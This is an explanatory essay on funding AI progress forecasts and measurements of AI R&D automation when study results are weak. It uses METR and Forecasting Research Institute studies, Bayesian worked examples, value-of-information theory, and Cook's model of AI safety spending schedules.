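# Funding forecasts and measurements of AI progress when each result is weak

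## What is being funded and why its results are weak

Philanthropic foundations and a few governments pay researchers to forecast how fast artificial intelligence will advance and to measure how much work AI systems already do. The forecasts are usually AI timelines, estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Much of the measurement concerns AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development, because AI that speeds up its own improvement could advance faster than any forecast based on past trends. The field is young and the systems change within months, so few studies produce conclusive answers.

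A funder in this field may face a choice like this hypothetical one. A foundation has $300,000 to spend. A research group proposes to spend a year studying whether a leading AI company will have automated most of its research and development by the end of 2028, and says openly that it expects to report something like "probably, but we are not sure". The same $300,000 would pay for a security project that would deliver a definite product.

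Real grantees write such reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, thought AI was probably speeding up software developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### The kinds of work on offer

In an expert panel, researchers ask specialists for dates or probabilities and return with new questions at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, runs a panel called LEAP. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month and also maps the views of the general public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on one round, which covered the effect of AI on AI research. (A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven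 record of accurate short-range forecasts.) The answers are judgmental forecasts, which means that people weigh the evidence and give a number. *Request for Proposals*, from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), distinguishes them from forecasts that a statistical model computes from large sets of structured data.

Researchers compute model-based timelines by fitting a curve to past data and working out when it will cross a chosen threshold. The result still depends on their judgment, because they choose both the curve and the threshold.

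Capability tests supply much of the data for those curves. METR's best-known test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Why donate?* gives the original finding, that the time horizon doubled about every seven months over six years, and calls the work central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects.

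Experiments on workers measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output from using AI. Researchers usually choose at random which people or tasks get AI and withhold it from the rest. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports field experiments of this general kind in the daily operations of two outsourcing companies, PSG Global Solutions and Teleperformance.

Company statistics on automation come from AI developers, who count how much of their work AI does or estimate how much it speeds them up. Outsiders can sometimes check these statistics. METR worked at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80%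 of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share quite uncertain too.

### Three sources of low confidence

A low-confidence result is one that should change a careful reader's beliefs only a little. A result can be low-confidence for three reasons, and more than one applies to many results.

A result is imprecise when the data fit a wide range of answers. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An increase of 1.3 times would be a modest boost, while 3 times would mean the company does in four months what used to take a year.

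A result is possibly biased when something in the method may push the answer in one direction, however much data the researchers collect. In METR's developer experiment, people who disliked working without AI did not take part or withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with, which probably made the measured speedup too small. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have narrowed the interval around the estimate without correcting this bias.

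Indirectness is the gap between what a study measured and what the decision-maker needs to know. In LEAP, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. It then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These can differ a great deal, since an expert may be nearly certain that progress will be slow and still expect a fifth of her colleagues to describe it otherwise. Critics pointed this out, and the institute revised both its report and its announcement, according to the comments under its post *Introducing LEAP*.

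A single estimate can also have several weaknesses. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is not the whole company's. METR also had doubts about its own preferred index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore overstate the real improvement. Readers outside Anthropic cannot see most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic used its right to redact it.

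### How far a weak result should move a belief

Someone has to turn "probably" into a number before it can be used in a calculation. Coefficient Giving, which closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, said it wanted explicit probabilities partly because readers otherwise have to guess whether "probably" means a 60% chance or a 90% chance.

Suppose that before seeing the study, the foundation in the invented example believes there is a 30% chance that a leading company will have automated most of its R&D by the end of 2028. This is its prior. The probability it should hold after seeing the study is its posterior. The foundation gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the rival hypothesis is true.

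Say the study would come out as "probably yes" 60% of the time if the company is going to reach that point, and 40% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a "probably yes" is then 60/40, or 1.5. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- prior odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- posterior odds: 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64
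- posterior probability: 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.39, or about 39%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 situations like this one, 30 are heading for automation, and the study's result is "probably yes" in 18 of them. The result is also "probably yes" in 28 of the 70 that are not heading for automation. So 18 of the 46 positive results are correct, or 39%. The result is "probably not" in the remaining 54 cases, 12 of which are heading for automation, so a "probably not" would lower the foundation's belief to about 22%.

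If the foundation spends $300,000, it can expect its probability estimate to rise by nine percentage points or fall by eight. A result with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the estimate from 30% to about 90%.

All three weaknesses pull the likelihood ratio towards 1, where a result is equally probable under both hypotheses and so provides no evidence for either. Bias is the clearest example. A better study might give a "yes" 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% when it is false. Its ratio would be 4, and a "yes" would raise the foundation's estimate from 30% to 63%. If there were an even chance that a flaw in the method produces a "yes" whatever the facts are, the "yes" rates would rise to 90% and 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and a "yes" would raise the estimate only to 39%. A "no" from this flawed study would still be quite informative, because the flaw can only produce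 a "yes". Knowing the direction of a bias is therefore useful. METR, for example, could at least treat its developer estimate as a probable lower bound.

Readers have to estimate a study's likelihood ratio themselves, and two sensible readers may disagree. They may also start from different priors. A ratio of 1.5 takes a sceptic from 5% to about 7% and a believer from 80% to about 86%. Reactions to METR's Anthropic report differed partly because of such differences in priors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said he had made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on METR's staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone with that expectation has to update much more on a finding of about 2 times.

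### Who pays, and how much

The largest disclosed grants go to organisations rather than single studies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), lists nine payments from Coefficient Giving in *Our Funding*. They total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million received in October 2026. The smallest was $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A mid-sized payment of $4.1 million for general support covered two years, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025).

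Open Philanthropy has given the Forecasting Research Institute both large and small grants. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records $10.08 million over three years, and lists smaller awards of $60,000 to analyse old forecasts and $150,000 for a project with forecasters who disagree about AI. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1.07 million over two years for a panel of AI experts. METR's first large-scale funding came from a collective of donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint programme with the research organisation RAND to test for dangerous capabilities, of which METR received about $17 million.

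These sums are large for research groups but small for the main donor. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion. The $10.08 million for the Forecasting Research Institute and an $8.5 million grant to Epoch AI that year were less than 2% of the total.

Researchers planning a single study like the one in the invented example would more likely apply to an open call. Coefficient Giving's call closed in February 2026. The EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* makes early-stage grants and includes forecasting in its scope. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites work on automated forecasting systems. The British government runs the fund described in the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), which is open to AI safety research in general, so measurement projects compete there with work on technical defences.

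| Funder | Usual size of one grant | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (closed call) | $100,000 to $1 million | $8–10 million planned, later cut back |
| EA Funds | $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | about $1 million to start with |
| Foresight Institute | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $4.5–5.5 million a year |
| AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million |

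The UK government announced the £5 million total. It normally pays only after a project has ended and it has approved the final report, which must be difficult for small groups without reserves. EA Funds, by contrast, has made many small grants. Its new fund replaces one that, according to EA Funds, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $43,000 each on average. Foundations with no particular focus on AI risk also fund related work. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave $179,651 for a study of how AI coding assistants affect coordination in scientific software teams.

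Funding sources may also bias the results. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Epoch AI takes contracts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. It discloses these contracts and says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes from the work.

### The cost of waiting

A foundation that finds this work too weak can wait for better evidence before funding it. Waiting has some merit, because later studies will have more data and perhaps better methods, and a weak result can do more harm than no result if people read too much into it.

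But the decisions that the evidence was meant to inform have to be made before the evidence is conclusive. If the foundation waits until it is certain whether automation will happen by the end of 2028, it may have to wait until that date, when there will be little left to prepare for. METR argues for early warnings in general because events could move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. Its Anthropic report suggests that even weak evidence can arrive late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report as showing that the company had probably crossed it already.

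Some evidence also becomes harder to collect over time. An experiment on uplift needs people who will work without AI, and METR found such people harder to recruit as the tools spread and expects the problem to get worse. If a funder delays such an experiment, it may become too expensive to run, or only unusual workers may take part.

A longer study does not necessarily give a stronger answer either, because AI tools may change while it runs. METR's first developer experiment, on tools from early 2025, found that AI made tasks take about 19% longer. A year later, METR believed that developers were faster with AI than those estimates implied. If it had spent that year narrowing the first estimate, it would have had a more precise figure for tools that developers were ceasing to use. Whether nine percentage points are worth $300,000 now depends on what the foundation would do differently at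 39% than at 30%. This is a question about the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after a result instead of before it.

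## What a study is worth before it is done

A study is worth paying for if its result could lead the foundation to make a better decision than it would have made without it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer showed how to calculate the value of such information for managers who can pay for an experiment before they choose. Ronald Howard took up the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), arguing that how much an uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

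The foundation does the calculation before anyone has seen a result. It lists the results the study could have, and for each one works out which option would then be best and what that option would pay on average. It averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of the result. Then it subtracts what the best option would pay without the study. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this preposterior analysis, because the decision-maker is working with posteriors that nobody holds yet. In symbols:

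- value of a study = E[ max E(payoff | result) ] − max E(payoff)
- value of perfect information = E[ max payoff in the true state ] − max E(payoff)

Here E is an average weighted by probability, and max means taking the best available option. A study would provide perfect information if it were always right.

### Two plans and a tipping point

Take the foundation from the earlier example. Call progress fast if a leading AI company will have automated most of its R&D by the end of 2028, and slow if not. The foundation gives fast progress a probability of 30%. Suppose that it can carry out one of two plans, with these invented payoffs:

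| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 100 | 20 | 44 |
| Slow plan | 40 | 60 | 54 |

Without a study, the foundation chooses the slow plan, which is worth 54. If p is the probability of fast progress, the fast plan is worth 20 + 80p and the slow plan 60 − 20p. The two are equal at p = 0.4. Above that, the foundation should switch to the fast plan, whose advantage grows by one unit with each percentage point.

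The study's cost has to be in the same units as the payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the unit doesn't have to be money. A clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug might count patients cured, and measure the cost of further testing by how many fewer patients recover during the trial. Their method does require each extra unit to matter as much as the last. We assume one unit is worth $100,000 to the foundation, so the $300,000 study costs 3 units.

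With perfect information, the foundation would choose the fast plan in the 30% of cases where progress is fast and the slow plan in the other 70%. It would get an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, which is 18 more than it gets now. A quicker method is to calculate the expected loss from choosing the slow plan. That plan is a mistake only if progress is fast, when it yields 60 units less than the fast plan, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this an opportunity loss and prove that the two methods always agree.

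The 18 units are the most that any study of this question can be worth to the foundation, so it can turn down a proposal that costs more than $1.8 million without asking how accurate the study would be.

### Studies that are right 60% or 70% of the time

The $300,000 study is right 60% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow. As calculated earlier, its result would put the foundation's probability of fast progress at either 39% or 22%. Both are below the 40% at which the foundation would change plans. It would carry out the slow plan either way, so the study is worth nothing to it.

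A study has no value to a funder if its result cannot change the funder's decision, however interesting that result is. The same study could still be valuable to somebody else. A funder with the same two plans and a prior of 40% would gain 4.8 units from it, and it would have some value to a funder with any prior between about 31% and 50%. A foundation that intends to publish the result should therefore consider who else would read it and how close those readers are to changing their minds.

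A study that is right 70% of the time is more useful. In 100 cases it gives a "fast" result 42 times, and progress is actually fast in 21 of those. A "fast" result therefore puts the probability of fast progress at 50%, which is high enough for the foundation to switch to the fast plan. Each correct switch gains 60 units, because the fast plan yields 100 where the slow plan would have yielded 40, and each false alarm loses 40. The average gain is (21 × 60 − 21 × 40) / 100 = 4.2 units, or $420,000. If this study also cost $300,000, the foundation would be $120,000 better off on average, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the net gain of sampling.

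Now suppose the foundation could buy two 60% studies whose errors are independent. (Studies that share data or methods would add less.) If the results conflict, they cancel out and the probability returns to 30%. Both studies come out "fast" in 22 cases out of 100, which raises the probability to 49% and puts the fast plan ahead by about 9.1 units. The pair is therefore worth 0.22 × 9.1 = 2.0 units, although either study alone is worth nothing.

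At 3 units each, the pair of studies is still a bad purchase. Buying them one at a time saves some money, because the foundation can skip the second study if the first result is "slow", when a second result could at most bring its estimate back to 30%. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe this way of planning, in which the decision-maker considers after each result whether the next experiment is worth doing. It lowers the expected cost from 6 units to about 4.4, which is still more than the 2.0 units the pair is worth.

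But suppose someone else has already paid for the first study and its result was "fast". The foundation now puts the probability of fast progress at 39%, and a second, independent study with 60% accuracy is worth about 4.3 units to it, well above the price. So the foundation should not fund this study as the first on its question, but should fund it as the second if the first result was "fast". A reviewer who scores each proposal only on its own accuracy would miss this difference.

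### Why a little information can be worth nothing

A single study in this example is worth nothing until its accuracy reaches about 61%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.46 units of value. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* derives the same pattern more generally. When the probabilities of the results change linearly, the value of the information does too, except that its slope changes wherever a result starts to lead to a different action.

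The flat stretch matters once accuracy costs money. Suppose researchers charge 0.3 units for each percentage point of accuracy above 50%, so the 60% study still costs 3 units.

| Accuracy | Value | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 6 | −1.8 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 9 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 13.4 | 12 | 1.4 |

At these prices the foundation should buy a very good study or none. The worst purchase is a study of just under 61%, because it is the most expensive study that is still worth nothing. A funder who gives every applicant a fifth of what they asked for, hoping to learn a little about everything, may be buying studies like this.

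The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that small amounts of information can be worthless in a much wider class of decisions. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate and extend their theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let V(θ) be the expected payoff. The theorem assumes that the possible states of the world and the possible results are both finite in number. The probabilities of the results must change smoothly as θ rises from zero. The best action must also change continuously, starting from an action that is the same for every result. Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0, or V′(0) = 0.

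A small increase in information from zero has two effects. It changes how likely each result is, which doesn't affect the payoff as long as every result leads to the same action. It also lets the decision-maker adjust the action slightly after each result. This makes almost no difference either, because the action was already the best one and payoffs are nearly flat around their peak. The explanation is simpler for the foundation, which has only two plans to choose from. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains it using regions of belief. Each of the foundation's plans is best over a range of probabilities, and information that leaves the foundation inside its present range has no value.

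If a very small amount of information is worth nothing but a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity. Chade and Schlee report that Radner and Stiglitz drew several conclusions from it, including that people will not buy information in small quantities, that a slight change in price can make demand jump, and that people will tend to specialise in producing information. This gives funders a reason to prefer a few substantial studies to many small ones, at least when the studies address different questions. Small studies of the same question can add up, as the pair of 60% studies did.

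### Small studies that do pay

Chade and Schlee (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2002) show what happens when some of the theorem's conditions fail. One case is a decision-maker who is exactly undecided, as the foundation would be if its prior were 40% instead of 30%. A study even slightly more accurate than a coin toss would then settle the decision, and each percentage point of accuracy above 50% would be worth about half a unit, starting with the first.

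A study can also have value if it has only a small chance of a conclusive result. Researchers might look for a piece of evidence that cannot exist if progress is slow, with a 10% chance of finding it if progress is fast. They will usually find nothing, and the foundation's estimate will stay close to 30%. But if they do find it, the foundation can switch with no risk of a false alarm. This study is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.8 units, whereas the 60% study is worth nothing even though it always produces a result. If the chance of finding the evidence when progress is fast were 20%, the study would be worth 3.6 units, enough to cover a price of $300,000, even though it would find nothing 94 times out of 100.

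Chade and Schlee prove that the result does not depend on the units chosen for θ, which has no natural scale. If the first bit of information has zero marginal value but a positive marginal cost, value minus cost initially falls below its starting point, however θ is rescaled.

But it does matter how a study's quality varies with spending. In several models where the buyer pays for independent observations with normally distributed errors, the first observations are valuable and later ones less so. This is not a general rule either. Chade and Schlee found a case with the same kind of observations and a simple quadratic payoff in which each extra observation is worth more than the one before. They also cite a proof by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the value of extra observations must eventually decline if there are finitely many actions and states, as there are for the foundation.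 Chade and Schlee call the conditions for zero marginal value at the start strong, but they consider increasing returns of some kind hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value in any decision. The condition depends only on how the information changes near zero, not on what the decision-maker wants.

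Whitmeyer measures the amount of information in a study by how far it is expected to move beliefs from the prior, with large moves counting more than proportionally. Many different studies can contain the same amount of information by this measure. If the decision-maker gets the most useful of them, the first small amount of information always has positive value, and each equal addition is worth no more than the one before. If she gets the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

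The proof uses a lottery ticket for a study, which also works in the example. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying for the 70% study is worth 0.42 units, even though it provides very little information on average. The 60% study is worth less than the ticket because it always moves the foundation's belief a little but never past the tipping point. A funder with a small budget should therefore ask applicants how likely their study is to produce a result that crosses that point, and should be fairly willing to accept a low probability if the price is low.

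### The cost of delay

So far we have assumed that the foundation receives its results instantly. Raiffa and Schlaifer divide the total loss from a decision into the loss from experimenting instead of choosing at once and the loss from choosing wrongly afterward. The first part includes the loss from delay as well as the researchers' fee.

Suppose the 70% study takes a year and the foundation carries out the slow plan in the meantime. The only penalty for switching afterwards is that a fast plan begun a year late achieves less if progress is fast. If the late plan achieves 90 units in that case instead of 100, the value of the study drops from 4.2 units to 2.1. If it achieves 80, a loss of one fifth, the study is worth nothing, because the two plans have the same expected value after a "fast" result.

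This kind of delay is especially awkward for research on AI timelines, because the foundation loses most by waiting if progress is fast, which is what the study is meant to find out. Perfect information would keep more of its value despite the delay, and would still be worth 12 units if the fast plan yielded 80 when adopted late.

A delay does more harm if neither plan can begin until the result is in. The foundation expects 58.2 units with the 70% study and 54 without it, so a delay that reduced every payoff by a little over 7% would make the study a net loss even if the study were free. A shorter, less accurate study may then be better, provided its accuracy stays above the threshold. The foundation could also reduce the loss from switching late by starting the parts of the fast plan that are cheap or slow to set up. It makes sense to compare the cost of that preparation with the cost of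 the study.

### The cost of being misled

On average, free information cannot hurt someone who interprets it correctly, because she can always ignore it and do what she had planned. False alarms do not change this. The 4.2 units for the 70% study already account for the 21 cases in 100 where the foundation switches by mistake.

The guarantee fails if the foundation misjudges how accurate a study is. If it mistakes the 60% study for a 70% study and switches after a "fast" result, it will be right in 18 cases and wrong in 28, and on average will lose only 0.4 units. If the study is no better than a coin toss, the average loss is 5 units, more than the foundation would have gained from a real 70% study.

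Hidden bias has a similar effect. In an earlier example, a study was otherwise right 80% of the time, but a flaw in its method had a 50% chance of producing a "yes" regardless of the facts. A foundation that did not know about the flaw would expect to gain 8.8 units but would actually lose 0.6. A foundation that did know would not switch plans on a "yes", so it would lose only the fee. A "no" would lower its probability to about 10%, but it would already be following the slow plan and would not change course.

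These calculations assume that only the foundation acts on the result. Chade and Schlee limit their analysis to a single decision-maker and expect that extending it to several would be difficult. Economists have long known that public information can leave people worse off, because everyone reacts to it and changes the conditions they all face. For instance, a published finding that AI progress is fast could encourage companies to speed up. The size of such an effect is hard to guess, but it should count against any study whose results many people will read.

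### If the inputs are guesses

One objection is that the foundation made up every number in the calculation. It does not know that its prior should be 30% or that the fast plan would be worth 100, and the output cannot be more reliable than the inputs. One way to test the objection is to change the inputs and see how much the answers change.

| Study | Value at a prior of 25% | At 30% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
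| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Perfect information | 15 | 18 | 21 |

The objection is partly correct. At a price of 3 units ($300,000), the 70% study is worth buying at a prior of 30% or 35% but not at 25%, and few people could say with confidence which of these matches their beliefs about AI. The 60% study's value of exactly zero also depends on the assumed payoffs. If the fast plan paid 105 instead of 100 under fast progress, the tipping point would fall to about 38% and the study would be worth 0.5 units. But the ceiling stays between 15 and 21 units at all of these priors, and the 60% study is not worth 3 units at any of them, so a foundation can turn it down at that price without knowing whether it is worth 0 or 0.5.

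Raiffa and Schlaifer faced the same objection and answered that a decision-maker who refuses to write the numbers down still has to rely on some. They complained that statisticians of their time regarded the conventional cut-offs of 5% and 95% with "superstitious awe". They also argued that a responsible manager's judgments usually rest on substantial objective evidence, so writing them down makes the decision more objective. This argument is convincing for a manufacturer with years of sales records, but less so for a foundation estimating the probability of something that has never happened. For real AI forecasts, the payoffs are also at least as hard to estimate as the prior.

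A foundation that cannot settle on one prior can work with a range and judge each course of action by its worst case. Whitmeyer extends his result to such decision-makers and finds that returns still never increase for well-chosen studies. If the range is 25% to 35%, the slow plan is worth at least 53 units without a study. Running the 70% study and switching whenever it comes out "fast" is worth at least 56.5. The study therefore raises the foundation's worst-case expected value by 3.5 units, though the foundation still has to trust the study's accuracy and its own payoffs.

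The list of options is a guess as well. Decision theorists call a situation a small world if someone could, at least in principle, foresee everything that might follow from each choice, as in chess. A comment under *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a world in which you can "look before you leap". AI policy is hardly a small world. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted that people use intuition to choose which options to compare, and recommended formal methods only for the parts of a decision where they are worth the effort. If researchers measuring the speed of progress think of a third plan worth 70 in either case, the foundation gains 16 units, almost as much as from perfect information. The formula includes that gain only if someone thought of the plan before the study.

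## How much better AI forecasts would change decisions

The payoffs in the two-plan example are invented, so they don't show how much AI forecasts matter to real funders. Tristan Cook approached that question in 2022 by modelling how fast a funder of AI safety work should spend its money. Money saved for later will come too late if powerful AI arrives soon, but if powerful AI is decades away, a funder that spends quickly gives up years of investment growth and may have little left when the work matters most.

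### A model of when to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagined a single funder that controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Its goal is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of what the human mind can do. Each year the funder spends some of its money on safety research and some on gaining influence over whoever is developing AGI, and invests the rest. Doubling the spending on research or influence produces less than twice the progress. Past work also loses value, because research goes out of date and the companies the funder has influence over may fall behind.

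Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success only a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. The funder picks the spending schedule that maximises

- U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the probability that it turns out well if it arrives then. The discount rate d allows for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless first. A forecast enters the calculation only through p(t).

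The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the values himself, and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". He put the starting budget at $4 billion and the discount rate at 2% a year, and guessed that doubling research spending would make research grow 1.23 times as fast. He also assumed that the funder's money was growing at 20% a year. That growth rate relied on an estimate of donors' wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune, the same figures imply growth of about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer tested slower growth and found that it lowers the best spending rate, but not to the 3% a year or less that funders were then spending.

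With Cook's inputs, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive:

| Median arrival of AGI | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% a year | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

Timing matters much less in other models. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes one in which the best rate is at most 5% a year, even for a funder who expects AGI soon. A funder who trusted that model would have much less use for a better forecast.

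### What a change of mind is worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the model to a funder who is undecided between two forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The "short" forecast has a median of 2027 and a 50% chance of arrival between 2025 and 2030. The "medium" forecast was the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, which had a median of 2039 and a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060.

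Let q be the funder's old probability that the short forecast is right and r its new one. Write s(q) for the schedule that is best given q, and U(s; r) for how well a schedule s performs if r is correct. Then

- gain from re-planning = U(s(r); r) / U(s(q); r) − 1

A funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and re-plans, raises their chance of success by about 40%. A funder who moves the other way raises it by about 20%. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 28%. At medium difficulty, the main model gives gains of 35% and 20%, and an alternative version, in which a team decides when to stop building up its abilities and start using them, gives 45% and 18%.

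Small changes in belief are worth much less. Cook found little or no gain when the funder's probability moved by less than 10 percentage points, and very little when it moved from 40% to 60%. This is because payoffs are nearly flat around the best schedule, which is also the reason behind the Radner-Stiglitz theorem. If the gain grew with the square of the change, a 10-point move would be worth a hundredth as much as a complete reversal, or 0.4%. The $300,000 study in the earlier example would move the foundation's belief by eight or nine points.

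The 40% figure assumes that the funder has already changed its mind, because the formula judges both schedules by the new belief, so it isn't the value of a study of timelines. Before the study, a funder has to allow for the chance that it won't change its mind. If it gives short timelines a probability of 10%, it can expect a study to bring it close to certainty in them at most about one time in ten, so that possibility is worth at most about 4%. Cook notes that people should not expect their beliefs to rise or fall on average, so someone at 60% who may rise to 80% must also allow for falling. The 40% figure is more relevant to outsiders who already believe in short timelines and wonder how much good they would do by convincing a funder who does not.

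The gain from a better forecast also depends on which mistake the funder is making. If safety is hard, Cook finds the largest gains for a funder that was wrongly confident in short timelines and would have spent its money too early. The gains are smallest if safety is easy, probably because the funder is then likely to succeed on any reasonable schedule. Cook also thought funders were spending too slowly even for medium timelines. If so, they should have spent more whichever forecast they believed, and a better forecast would only have helped them decide how much more.

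Cook's dates also need adjusting, because he wrote at the end of 2022. A funder with the same number of years ahead of it today would be choosing between medians of about 2031 and 2043.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Cook took the funder's new belief as given. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would change people's beliefs about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and for events before then that would substantially change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of extinction after each possible outcome.

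The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters first rated them, taking about a minute on each. The researchers then picked a subset for closer study and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. The superforecasters estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

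Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat one-sided, because people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake. Two of the popular questions, about AI films and chess played by language models, scored 0.00%.

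The scores were also low in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the theoretical maximum. The highest score for any question was 6.34%, for one that resolves in 2050. It asks whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people, and whether experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

The maximum is the score of a question whose answer would settle whether AI causes extinction. If H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a probability p, the score is

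- score = 1 − E[H(belief after the answer)] / H(belief before it)

This is the share of her uncertainty that a forecaster expects the answer to remove. McCaslin and colleagues call it a value of information, but it measures expected movement in belief, not the expected gain from a better decision. Applying both measures to the foundation with a 30% prior shows how far they can differ:

| Study | Uncertainty removed | Value to the foundation |
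|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 2.8% | 0 |
| 5% chance of finding conclusive evidence if progress is fast | 3.0% | 0.9 units ($90,000) |
| Right 65% of the time | 6.3% | 1.9 units ($190,000) |
| Right 70% of the time | 11.4% | 4.2 units ($420,000) |
| Perfect information | 100% | 18 units ($1.8 million) |

The first two studies remove almost the same amount of uncertainty, but only the second can change the foundation's plan. The table also suggests that 6.34% is more useful than it looks. A study that removed that much of the foundation's uncertainty would be right about 65% of the time and would have some value to the foundation.

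The questions in the institute's study would be valuable only to someone whose decisions the answers could change. In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters considered two events together: the million deaths, and a panel of experts concluding that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction would become feasible and cheap to make. On average, they gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case they would raise their probability of extinction from 0.94% to 6.21%. That increase would change the decision of a government that would take drastic measures at 5% but not of one that would wait for 10%, even though the questions' scores are the same for both.

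The scores also assume that the forecaster learns the answer. A funder who pays today for a forecast on a question that resolves in 2030 gets only part of that information, unless the forecast is certain and correct.

The study's own results are weak. It had only eight raters, so one person could greatly change a score. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems will shut many people out of things like bank accounts and elections. Its average score was 3.55%, but one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%, and without him the average would be about 0.5%. He thought the event very unlikely, but said it would raise his probability of extinction a hundredfold. The raters' conditional forecasts were often incoherent at first, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

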